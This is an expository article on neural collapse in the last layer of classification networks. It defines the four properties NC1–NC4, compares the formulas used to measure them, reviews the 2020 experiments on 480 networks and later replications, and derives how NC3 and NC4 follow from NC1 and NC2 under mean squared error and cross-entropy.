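# Neural collapse: the four properties NC1 to NC4 in classifiers trained on balanced data

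## What neural collapse is and how it is measured

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layer of neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. If training continues well after the network has learned to classify every training example correctly, the activations that reach the final layer cluster by class. The centres of the clusters move as far apart as they can, and the weights of the final layer line up with those centres. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named the phenomenon after finding it in 480 trained networks, which covered three common image classifier designs and seven datasets. The finding was surprising because a modern network has many more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, so its final layer might have been more or less arbitrary, different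 for every dataset and design.

Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse through four properties, NC1 to NC4. Whether a network has collapsed can therefore have a different answer for each property, and each answer depends on the quantity a researcher chooses to compute.

### The classifier and its training

All layers of the network except the last compute a function that turns an input, such as an image, into a vector h of d numbers, the feature vector. The last layer is linear. It holds a weight matrix W with K rows w_1, …, w_K, one for each class, and a bias b_c for each class, and it gives class c the score

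z_c = ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c.

The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Neural collapse concerns only h, W and b, whatever the architecture that produces h.

The standard setting has balanced data, meaning that each of the K classes has the same number n of training examples. Training lowers a loss function, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each small batch of examples, the optimiser computes the gradient of the loss and moves the weights a step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and many recipes add momentum, a running total of earlier gradients that keeps the weights moving in their recent direction. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

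Two loss functions dominate this literature. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class c:

−log( exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ).

Mean squared error (MSE) penalises the squared distance between the vector of scores and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

Both losses can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly. Suppose a three-class network gives an example the scores 2, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is about 0.24. Doubling all the scores to 4, 0 and 0 changes no decision but reduces the loss to about 0.04. The terminal phase of training is the period in which the error is zero or nearly zero and the optimiser continues to reduce the loss. Papyan and colleagues defined its start as the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9%,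 or 99.6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They set the threshold below 100% because several of the datasets contain wrong labels that can keep a network from fitting every example.

Doubling the scores forever would require ever larger weights, and weight decay works against that by pulling the weights towards zero with a strength λ. In the coupled form, the optimiser adds λ times the weights to the gradient before computing its step. In the decoupled form, it computes the step from the loss alone and separately multiplies the weights by a factor slightly below one. The two forms are equivalent for SGD without momentum, but they differ in Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its gradients. Adam rescales coupled decay along with the gradient, while its variant AdamW applies the decay without rescaling it. Zhao,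 Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, found that this difference affects whether a network collapses.

### The four properties

Write h_{c,i} for the feature vector of the i-th training example of class c. The class mean μ_c is the average of the n feature vectors of class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average of the K class means. Two d × d matrices then split the spread of the features into two parts. The within-class covariance records how examples scatter around their own class mean:

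Σ_W = (1/Kn) Σ_c Σ_i (h_{c,i} − μ_c)(h_{c,i} − μ_c)ᵀ.

The between-class covariance records how the class means scatter around the global mean:

Σ_B = (1/K) Σ_c (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ.

The within-class covariance Σ_W and the between-class covariance Σ_B sum to the total covariance of the features. The trace of Σ_W, written Tr Σ_W, is the average squared distance of a feature vector from its class mean, and Tr Σ_B is the average squared distance of a class mean from the global mean.

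Let M be the d × K matrix whose columns are the centred class means μ_c − μ_G. With an arrow for convergence as training proceeds, the four properties are these:

- NC1, variability collapse. The features of all training examples of a class converge to their class mean: Σ_W → 0.
- NC2, simplex structure. The centred class means converge to equal lengths and to equal, maximally wide angles. For every pair of different classes, ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_c′ − μ_G‖ → 0 and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_c′ − μ_G) → −1/(K−1).
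- NC3, self-duality. The weight vectors of the classifier converge to the centred class means, up to one common scale: Wᵀ/‖W‖_F − M/‖M‖_F → 0, where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
- NC4, nearest class mean. The decision of the classifier becomes the same as picking the class whose mean lies closest to the feature vector: argmax_c (⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

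If every feature vector in the network shrank to the origin, Σ_W would vanish, but the classes would be indistinguishable. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) therefore adds to NC1 the requirement that Σ_B stay away from zero as Σ_W goes to zero.

The target of NC2 has a name, the simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Its standard form is the set of K columns of the matrix

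S = √(K/(K−1)) · (I − (1/K) 11ᵀ),

where I is the K × K identity matrix and 1 is the column of K ones. Each column has length one, and any two of them have cosine −1/(K−1). Rotating the whole arrangement or stretching it by a common factor leaves it a simplex ETF, so NC2 fixes the shape of the class means and leaves their orientation and size open.

A cosine of −1/(K−1) corresponds to the largest angle that K vectors can all make with one another. If K unit vectors have the same cosine a between every pair, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K−1)a. This cannot be negative, so a is at least −1/(K−1). When a equals −1/(K−1), the vectors sum to zero.

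NC1 to NC4 are four properties of one configuration, and they emerge together over the same stretch of training. Descriptions of neural collapse often call them phases, which wrongly suggests that one finishes before the next begins. Tirer and colleagues describe them as "simultaneous phenomena". In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) tracked a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that the measures for NC2 and NC3 declined in parallel with the one for NC1. However, Zhao and colleagues report that some networks reach only some of the properties, which they call partial neural collapse.

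### Three classes in a plane

The smallest case that shows the whole geometry has K = 3 classes and features with d = 2 coordinates. The class means can be (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). They have length one and sum to zero, so the global mean is the origin. The angle between any two is 120 degrees, and its cosine is −1/2, which equals −1/(K−1) for K = 3. In general, a simplex ETF of K vectors needs only K − 1 dimensions.

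If the network has fully collapsed, every training example's feature vector equals its class mean, which is (1, 0) for the first class. Each row of W points in the same direction as the corresponding class mean. With equal biases, the classifier divides the plane into three wedges of 120 degrees, each with a class mean on its centre line. The linear classifier and the nearest-class-mean rule both assign a new feature vector at (0.3, 0.1) to the first class, because (1, 0) is the class mean with which it has the largest inner product and also the closest one.

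The target cosine between class means approaches zero as the number of classes K grows. For K = 10 it is −1/9, about −0.11, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 96 degrees. For K = 1000 it is −1/999, about −0.001, so the class means are almost perpendicular. A measured cosine near zero is therefore far from the target with three classes but close to it with a thousand.

### Measures of NC1

In real networks, features scatter around their class means, so a measure of NC1 has to compare that scatter with the distance between classes. Papyan and colleagues used Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, a noise-to-signal ratio that rescales the scatter within classes by the scatter between them. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when a matrix is singular. Σ_B is singular whenever d is K or larger, because K centred means span at most K − 1 dimensions. Tirer and colleagues used the simpler ratio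 Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B, which is easier to handle in proofs and is zero only when Σ_W is zero.

The triangle shows how the two compare. Let each feature vector be its class mean plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in both coordinates, so that Σ_W = σ²I. The three means give

Σ_B = (1/3) Σ_c μ_c μ_cᵀ = I/2,

and hence Σ_B† = 2I. The first measure is Tr(2σ²I)/3 = 4σ²/3. For the rival, Tr Σ_W = 2σ² and Tr Σ_B = 1, so the ratio is 2σ². The same cloud of points gets a value half as large again from one formula as from the other.

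The gap between the two measures is much wider in realistic dimensions. Suppose K class means of length r form a simplex ETF in d dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The pseudo-inverse measure is then (K−1)²σ²/(Kr²), and the trace ratio is dσ²/r². For ten classes, 512 features and σ equal to one tenth of r, the values are 0.081 and 5.12. They differ because the pseudo-inverse measure includes only noise in the K − 1 directions spanned by the centred means, whereas the trace ratio includes noise in all 512. The pseudo-inverse measure also grows roughly in proportion to K at a fixed noise level, so its values on a ten-class dataset and a hundred-class dataset are not directly comparable.

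Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and split the within-class scatter into the part inside the span of the centred class means and the part outside it. The inside part fell steadily while the outside part kept rising. They explain that the loss need not prevent this, because when d exceeds K, some directions in feature space are perpendicular to every weight vector w_c, and noise along them changes no score. Only a penalty that affects the features themselves would remove this noise. Σ_W → 0 is therefore a stronger condition than a falling value of Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, and Xu and Liu doubt that ordinary training meets it.

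The pseudo-inverse is also numerically sensitive. It replaces each non-zero eigenvalue of Σ_B with its reciprocal, so a tiny eigenvalue has a very large effect. In the ImageNet network the 999th eigenvalue was about 0.002, whose reciprocal is 500, and the software's cut-off for treating an eigenvalue as zero can change the result. Xu and Liu proposed an index that avoids this problem by inverting the total covariance Σ_T instead, 1 − Tr(Σ_T† Σ_B)/rank(Σ_B), which runs from 0 for full collapse to 1. To reduce computation when d is large, *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) uses the class-distance normalised variance. For each pair of classes, this is the average of their two variances divided by the squared distance between their means.

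For the noisy triangle the four measures give:

| Measure of NC1 | Value for noise σ | Value at σ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K | 4σ²/3 | 0.0085 |
| Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B | 2σ² | 0.0128 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | 2σ²/3 | 0.0043 |
| Index of Xu and Liu | 2σ²/(1 + 2σ²) | 0.0126 |

NC1 values from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers use the same formula, and even then the number of classes matters. Zhao and colleagues compute the pseudo-inverse version, while Rupa computes the trace ratio, as do Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*.

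### Measures of NC2, NC3 and NC4

For NC2, Papyan and colleagues tracked three numbers: the standard deviation of the lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ divided by their average, the standard deviation of the pairwise cosines, and the average of |cos + 1/(K−1)| over all pairs. They computed the same three for the rows of W. Later papers often combine them into one number. Kothapalli's review *Neural Collapse* (2022) takes the matrix of inner products between the normalised class means, scales it to Frobenius norm one, and reports its distance from the corresponding matrix for a simplex ETF.

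Some authors, including Rupa, check only the cosines, not the lengths. For centred class means, this is enough in the limit because equal lengths follow from the cosines. When all the cosines equal −1/(K−1), the only linear relation among the unit vectors, up to scaling, is that they sum to zero. Centred means also always sum to zero, so their lengths must be equal. The rows of W do not automatically sum to zero, so their lengths need a separate check.

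Similar-looking measures of NC3 can give quite different values. Papyan and colleagues scaled W and M to norm one and took the squared distance between Wᵀ and M. Zhao and colleagues base theirs on the unsquared distance. Rupa takes one minus the average cosine between w_c and μ_c − μ_G. If the weight vectors all have the same length, and so do the centred means, an average cosine of 0.95 gives 0.10 for the squared distance, 0.32 for the unsquared distance and 0.05 for the cosine measure.

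Other choices of measure change what is tested. Kothapalli's measure compares the product WM with the simplex pattern. Any part of w_c perpendicular to all the centred means does not affect that product, so the measure can reach zero while the weights still differ from the means. Gawade and colleagues replace the trained classifier with a ridge regression fitted to the features, so their measure describes the alignment of a good linear readout, which may differ from the one the network learned.

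NC4 has the simplest measure, the fraction of examples on which the network and the nearest-class-mean rule disagree. Papyan and colleagues counted disagreements on test images, with class means computed from the training images. Kothapalli's formula uses the training examples instead. Zhao and colleagues measure the fraction of examples on which the two agree, which should approach one instead of zero.

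NC4 is also the least informative of the four as a sign of collapse. Zhao and colleagues found that it held whenever training accuracy was close to 100%, whether or not the measures for NC1 to NC3 had fallen, and dropped it from their main results. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computes eight measures for NC1 to NC3 but omits NC4 on the ground that it is a behavioural consequence, not a geometric quantity. That seems broadly right, because well-separated clusters can make the two decision rules agree even when the class means do not form a simplex.

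### No agreed line between collapsed and not collapsed

All four properties are defined as limits, which no experiment reaches. Tirer and colleagues point out that in every paper with experiments, the measures fall and then level off above zero, at a value that varies with the dataset, architecture and training settings. They attribute this partly to the last layers, which cannot arbitrarily rearrange the features they receive from earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues also attribute it to the finite number of epochs and a learning rate that shrinks during training.

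The levels also differ between properties. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets, using the MSE loss, and averaged over ten runs per dataset. The values below are for the last hidden layer, at initialisation and in the terminal phase.

| Dataset | NC1, start | NC1, end | NC2, start | NC2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
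| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 | 1.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 | 1.27 | 0.19 |

NC1 here is the pseudo-inverse measure, and NC2 is the distance from the simplex pattern. NC1 fell by a factor of between about 300 and 37,000, and NC2 by a factor of between about 3 and 7. The disagreement rate for NC4 fell from roughly 0.9 to below 0.001. The final NC2 values are larger than the final NC1 values, but NC2 values of this size are typical and don't mean that the networks failed to reach NC2. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest NC2 and NC3 values in their runs were around 0.1, with NC1 about ten times lower. Tirer and colleagues treat the lower plateau of NC1 as a common observation that needs explaining.

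There is no agreed threshold for calling a network collapsed. Rupa uses a trace ratio below 0.01, but relaxes this to 0.05 for shallow networks and for certain activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied between layers), because those networks level off between 0.03 and 0.08 and would never reach 0.01. The triangle with σ = 0.08 would pass the 0.01 test on the pseudo-inverse measure but fail it on the trace ratio. Rupa also trained a network with cross-entropy alone for 600 epochs. It reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 10, but its trace ratio never fell below 0.076, so by this standard a network can spend nearly all of its training in the terminal phase without collapsing.

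Zhao and colleagues use no fixed threshold for collapse. They compare each measure with its value at initialisation, which represents no collapse, and with the smallest value any of their runs reached. For example, they count an NC1 of 0.05 for a network trained with SGD on Fashion-MNIST as strong collapse because it is more than 99% below its starting value. This approach is sensible within one set of experiments, but whether a network counts as strongly collapsed then depends on which other runs they happened to include.

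Zhao and colleagues also devised a test that can rule collapse out. The corners of a simplex ETF sum to zero, so if NC2 and NC3 both hold, the rows of W must also sum to zero, relative to their size. They call this condition NC0 and measure it by the length of w_1 + … + w_K, divided by d. If that length grows throughout training while the weights stay bounded, NC2 or NC3 must be failing, however small the other measures are. The weights need to be bounded because the formula does not divide by the size of W. When Zhao and colleagues did divide by it, the trends hardly changed in runs with substantial weight decay, but without weight decay the normalised version no longer tracked NC1 to NC3.

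## The 2020 measurements on 480 networks

No agreed value separates collapsed networks from the rest, so the evidence for neural collapse consists mostly of trends. Papyan and colleagues trained networks from three architecture families on seven image datasets and tracked the last layer throughout training. Their measures of collapse fell in the same way across datasets and architectures, and kept falling after the networks had almost stopped making training errors.

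### Data, networks and training

Four of the seven datasets have classes of equal size: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes) and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes, with only 500 labelled examples per class). Papyan and colleagues cut the other three down to equal class sizes. They kept 5,000 digits per class from MNIST, 4,600 per class from SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 600 photographs per class from ImageNet, less than half of what most ImageNet classes contain.

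The three families had all won image recognition contests. VGG is a plain stack of layers. ResNet has shortcuts that carry the input of each block of layers around the block and add it to the output. In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Papyan and colleagues chose the number of layers by trial and error, and mostly used deeper networks for harder data.

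| Dataset | Classes K | Examples per class n | VGG layers | ResNet layers | DenseNet layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 5,000 | 11 | 18 | 40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 6,000 | 11 | 18 | 250 |
| SVHN | 10 | 4,600 | 11 | 18 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 13 | 18 | 40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 13 | 50 | 250 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 500 | 13 | 50 | 250 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 600 | 19 | 152 | 201 |

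Papyan and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping used to enlarge a dataset. Augmentation shows the network a slightly different version of each image in every epoch, which keeps the features of a class scattered. Rupa left it out of later experiments for that reason. Papyan and colleagues also removed dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. In VGG they replaced it with batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance over the current batch. Removing dropout probably did not favour collapse, since *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that adding dropout noise often sped collapse up in preliminary runs.

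All the networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, using SGD with momentum 0.9. Weight decay was 10⁻⁴ on ImageNet and 5×10⁻⁴ on the other datasets. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. The learning rate dropped tenfold twice, at one half and three quarters of training on ImageNet and at one third and two thirds on the others.

For each dataset and architecture, Papyan and colleagues varied only the initial learning rate. They trained 480 networks, trying 25 values between 0.0001 and 0.25 for each of the 18 pairs outside ImageNet (450 networks) and 10 values between 0.01 and 0.25 for each of the three ImageNet architectures (30 networks). The published curves describe only 21 of these, the network from each pair with the lowest test error at the last epoch. These 21 were therefore not chosen for having collapsed, but the curves don't show how the other 459 behaved.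 With one run at each learning rate, the experiment also can't show how much the curves would vary between random initialisations.

A vertical line in each plot marks the start of the terminal phase, when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet. At these thresholds, a network can still misclassify 50 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images or 2,400 of the 600,000 from ImageNet, so "zero error" is only a rough description of the ImageNet networks at that line.

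### The evidence for each property

Papyan and colleagues saved the network at selected epochs, passed the training images through it and recorded the means and covariances of the last-layer features. They computed the measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 from these statistics and the classifier's weights.

The NC1 plots show Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K on a logarithmic scale. It fell as training went on and kept falling well into the terminal phase. This is the most striking of the curves, because a network that already classifies its training images correctly gains no training accuracy by pulling their features closer together. However, the quantity measures scatter only in the directions that separate class means, and for the ResNet with 152 layers on ImageNet, those number at most 999 out of 2,048. The falling curves are therefore compatible with the rise in scatter that Xu and Liu later measured in the remaining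 directions of a smaller ResNet.

All three measures of NC2 fell for both the centred class means and the rows of W. These measures are the spread of the lengths, the spread of the cosines and the average distance of the cosines from −1/(K−1). For the class means, the third is redundant in the limit, because the centred means sum to zero and equal lengths and angles then force every cosine to be −1/(K−1). The rows of W need not sum to zero, so for them the third measure is a separate test.

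The distance from −1/(K−1) is also weaker evidence when there are many classes. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02 in size, and the target for ImageNet is −0.001, so vectors with no special arrangement would already come within about 0.02 of it. In the 512 dimensions of an 18-layer ResNet, random directions miss the ten-class target of −0.11 by about 0.11 on average, so a distance near zero on CIFAR-10 needs some explanation.

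The NC2 curves do not rule out that the class means and the weight vectors each form a simplex but point in different directions, like two copies of a triangle with one rotated. The NC3 measure, the squared distance between the normalised Wᵀ and M, tests for this. It equals 0 when the two coincide and about 2 when their orientations are unrelated in a space of many dimensions. The distance fell during training, which is the evidence for NC3.

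Of the four properties, only NC4 was measured on test images. The share of test images on which the network and the nearest-class-mean rule disagreed tended to zero. Features of unseen images scatter more widely than those of training images, so agreement on them is a harder test. The network and the rule can still agree on the wrong class, and their agreement does not mean that the test features have collapsed.

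Papyan and colleagues also proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 under certain assumptions about the classifier. They found that test accuracy and robustness improved for most networks over the same epochs.

### What 21 curves can support

The measures moved in the same direction across the 21 pairs, even though the pairs differ in the number of classes by a factor of a hundred, in examples per class by a factor of twelve, and in depth from 11 layers to 250. This consistency is the strong part of the evidence, because an accident of one architecture or dataset would not produce it.

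The experiments provide much weaker evidence about causes. They deliberately varied only the initial learning rate, and the published curves do not compare learning rates. The terminal phase also overlaps with the cuts in the learning rate, which came at about epochs 117 and 233 outside ImageNet. Without runs at a constant rate, we cannot separate the effect of training past zero error from that of smaller steps. Training for 350 epochs also cannot establish a limit at infinite time, because a curve that is still falling may level off later, and the plateaus in later work suggest that many do.

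The conditions were also narrow. Every network was trained on images from equally sized classes, without augmentation, using SGD with one of two weight decay settings. Zhao and colleagues later found that networks trained with AdamW do not collapse in the same way.

### Repeating the measurements

Hui and colleagues ran the closest repetition. They used five of the seven datasets, the same three network families, cross-entropy and SGD with momentum 0.9, but lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in two cuts. Training ran for 80,000 steps, about 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, and brought the loss close to zero. They measured only NC1, reasoning that the other properties mean little without it.

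Hui and colleagues found that the within-class scatter of the training features collapsed in most of their settings. It did not always become negligible on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, and they single out the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as exceptions. Part of the remaining scatter may come from their formula, a trace ratio that includes scatter in every direction, unlike the 2020 measure.

Hui and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. They trained a ResNet on between 12,500 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, and a VGG network on subsets of Fashion-MNIST, and stopped each run when the loss reached 10⁻⁶. Larger training sets left more scatter when training stopped. They expect the scatter to vanish for every size if training continues forever, so they think more data only slows collapse. The final NC1 values in the 2020 curves for STL-10, with 500 examples per class, and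 Fashion-MNIST, with 6,000, therefore do not measure the same degree of progress.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) kept the 18-layer ResNet but varied the optimiser. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with SGD, Adam and LBFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. All four measures fell towards zero with each optimiser, but two of them differ from the 2020 measures. The NC4 measure is the length of b + Wμ_G, which checks whether the bias cancels the global mean, so the experiments did not test the nearest-class-mean rule. The NC2 measure uses only the rows of W, so neither it nor the NC3 measure, which compares the product WM with the simplex pattern, would detect a component of the class means perpendicular to all the weight vectors.

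In a more revealing experiment from the same work, the researchers replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. Sufficiently wide networks memorised these labels, and their last layers collapsed too. Wider networks reached lower training error and stronger collapse. With random labels, the images in a class have nothing in common except the label, so collapse on training data cannot depend on the network finding anything meaningful about the classes.

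*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) reports runs of the same architecture on the same two datasets without weight decay. The measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 still fell throughout training, but these runs do not show whether weight decay affects how close a network gets to neural collapse.

Neural collapse also appears with mean squared error (MSE), the other common loss. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the original three researchers report it on three networks and five datasets. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) also uses MSE on five datasets, with a fully connected network, a VGG and a ResNet, and extends the measurements to earlier layers.

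Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto followed that setup for their fully connected networks, with 4,096 units in each hidden layer. They averaged results over ten random seeds, whereas the 2020 study did not repeat its runs. Their weight decay of 10⁻⁵ was one-fiftieth of the 2020 setting for small datasets, but the measures of NC1, NC2 and NC4 still fell sharply.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also examined the scatter that remained within each class. They computed the correlations between all pairs of units in a layer, then compared the patterns from two random halves of the class. In the last hidden layer, the difference between halves, as a fraction of the difference between classes, rose from at most 0.11 at initialisation to between 0.26 and 0.72 in the terminal phase. They describe this as the opposite of what NC1 would lead one to expect. The conflict seems smaller than that, because a correlation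 divides out the size of the variation, so two units that barely vary can still have an erratic correlation. It is harder to dismiss their finding that, by the terminal phase, between 24% and 56% of the units in that layer, depending on the dataset, gave zero output for every example of a typical class. Most units in the layer gave zero output for some classes and were active for others, which none of the four properties describes.

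### Networks that stop short

Some later experiments did not reproduce the result so cleanly. With cross-entropy alone and the Adam optimiser, the trace ratio in Rupa's network stalled above 0.076, and Rupa had to switch the loss to MSE after 200 epochs to get collapse within a practical training time. This does not necessarily contradict the 2020 curves, because the two measures are on different scales. With ten classes whose means form a simplex, a trace ratio of 0.076 corresponds to a value of Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K between 0 and 0.068, depending on how much of the scatter lies in directions that separate the class means. If the scatter were equal in all directions of a 512-dimensional feature space, the value would be about 0.001, which most readers of the 2020 plots would call collapsed.

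Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Neural Collapse by Design*, arguing that standard cross-entropy training rarely reaches full collapse. If a network halves its classifier weights and doubles its features, every score stays the same, apart from the bias, but the weight decay penalty on the classifier shrinks. The optimiser can therefore reduce its objective by changing these sizes without improving any angle. This argument is sound when weight decay applies only to the classifier. Training usually decays the weights of every layer, which also limits the growth of the features, so the optimiser probably has less room to do this in practice than they suggest. Their own experiments, on four benchmarks including ImageNet, suggest that cross-entropy's problem is slow collapse as much as incomplete collapse. On four of five collapse measures, losses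 that fix the lengths of features and weights needed under 7.5% of the training steps to match the level cross-entropy eventually reached.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, which compares deep networks with the visual cortex, states that inspection of feature layers does not support neural collapse at all. It makes this claim in one sentence, citing other work, and does not specify whether the images came from the training set. The omission matters because the 2020 evidence for NC1 concerns only training images.

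*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports the clearest case of collapse failing to appear on training data. The experiments used benchmarks in which a class often appears with a misleading feature, such as Waterbirds, where most water birds are pictured over water. The networks were a 50-layer ResNet for two image datasets and BERT, a language model, for two text datasets. NC1 on the training data dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. These benchmarks differ from the 2020 datasets in several ways, including having groups of very unequal size, so the experiments do not show which difference prevented collapse.

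## How the four properties follow from one another

Papyan and colleagues proved that if a network's features have collapsed (NC1) and its class means form a simplex (NC2), then NC3 and NC4 must also hold, provided that the last layer is the best possible one for those features. The 2020 curves for NC3 and NC4 are therefore not independent evidence. There is one proof for mean squared error and another for cross-entropy. Both assume NC1 and NC2, so they do not explain how a network comes to satisfy them.

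### Mean squared error

Freeze every layer below the last, so that each training example has a fixed feature vector and only W and b can change. With MSE, finding the best W and b is then an ordinary linear regression of the one-hot labels on the features. Webb and Lowe (1990), in *The optimised internal representation of multilayer classifier networks performs nonlinear discriminant analysis*, solved this problem. For balanced data the solution is

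W = (1/K) Mᵀ Σ_T†,  b = (1/K) 1 − W μ_G,

where Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B is the total covariance of the features. The factor (1/K) Mᵀ is the covariance between labels and features, and Σ_T† corrects for how widely the features spread in each direction. The bias makes the average score of each class equal its average label, 1/K. The formula closely resembles linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936 and which uses Σ_W in place of Σ_T.

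Now suppose NC1 holds exactly, so Σ_W = 0. The total covariance is then Σ_B, which equals (1/K) M Mᵀ, and the factors of K cancel:

W = Mᵀ (M Mᵀ)† = M†.

The best weight matrix is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of centred means. This much needs no assumption about how the means are arranged.

NC2 determines the pseudo-inverse. If the centred means have length r and form a simplex, M has K − 1 non-zero singular values, all equal to r√(K/(K−1)). A pseudo-inverse transposes a matrix and replaces each non-zero singular value with its reciprocal. When the singular values are all equal, that amounts to transposing and multiplying by one number:

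W = α Mᵀ, with α = (K−1)/(K r²).

This is NC3. For the triangle of unit-length means in the plane, α is 2/3, so each weight row is two thirds of its class mean.

NC4 follows by completing the square. With these weights and biases, the score of class c is α⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + 1/K, so the highest score belongs to the class with the largest inner product ⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩. The squared distance from h to a class mean expands to

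‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because NC2 gives the centred means equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product. This holds for every vector h, including the features of images not used in training. The last step uses only the equal lengths, and the angles matter only for NC3. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (Beggas, 2026) gives the corresponding identity for a classifier without biases, where weights proportional to class prototypes of equal length produce the nearest-mean rule whatever the angles between the prototypes.

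*NEO* (2025) uses the formula for the bias to adapt a trained classifier to shifted test data. It subtracts the global mean of the shifted features and, for networks trained with MSE, sets every bias to 1/K.

Once the features have collapsed, many matrices W are equally good as the best possible classifier, because the features vary in only K − 1 directions. Adding to W any component perpendicular to those directions, and adjusting the bias to match, leaves every training score and the training loss unchanged. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest of these matrices, which is also the one that very weak weight decay on W would select. Without a preference for the smallest matrix, the proof does not establish NC3.

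Real networks train all their layers at once, so their last layer need not be optimal at any given moment. In *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) call the states in which it is optimal the central path. Tirer and colleagues report that Han et al. found that practical networks trained with MSE stay close to this path. At each stage, the loss was only slightly higher than it would have been with the best last layer for the current features. This supports the assumption, though perpendicular components of W would not show up in the loss gap.

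### Cross-entropy

Once the classifier separates the training examples, larger weights always lower the cross-entropy, so no W is best and a proof has to concern the direction in which the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed what that direction is. They considered fixed features, no weight decay, no bias and gradient descent with a sufficiently small step. For almost all separable datasets and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

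w_c(t) = ŵ_c log t + a bounded remainder,

where the vectors ŵ_c solve the max-margin problem: minimise Σ_c ‖w_c‖² subject to ⟨w_c − w_c′, h_{c,i}⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example and every wrong class c′. In words, the correct class must win by at least one everywhere, and the weights must be as small as that allows.

This happens because the loss contains exponentials. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin, which is the gap between the score of its correct class and the highest other score. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins have a noticeable effect. The weights become combinations of those examples, as in the max-margin solution.

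The weights converge to the max-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls like 1/log t, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. In a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the training loss dropped from 0.1 at epoch 50 to 0.00003 at epoch 4,000, while the norm of the weights only roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5.

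Papyan and colleagues put the collapsed features into the max-margin problem. All the examples of a class now impose the same constraint, which leaves one for each ordered pair of classes:

⟨w_c − w_c′, μ_c − μ_G⟩ ≥ 1.

Averaging these K(K−1) constraints, and using the fact that the centred means sum to zero, gives a single weaker one:

Σ_c ⟨w_c, μ_c − μ_G⟩ ≥ K − 1.

The smallest W that satisfies this inequality is αMᵀ, with the same α as for MSE. When the class means form a simplex, this W also gives a margin of exactly one for every pair of classes, so it satisfies all the original constraints and solves the original problem. NC3 follows, and NC4 follows as before.

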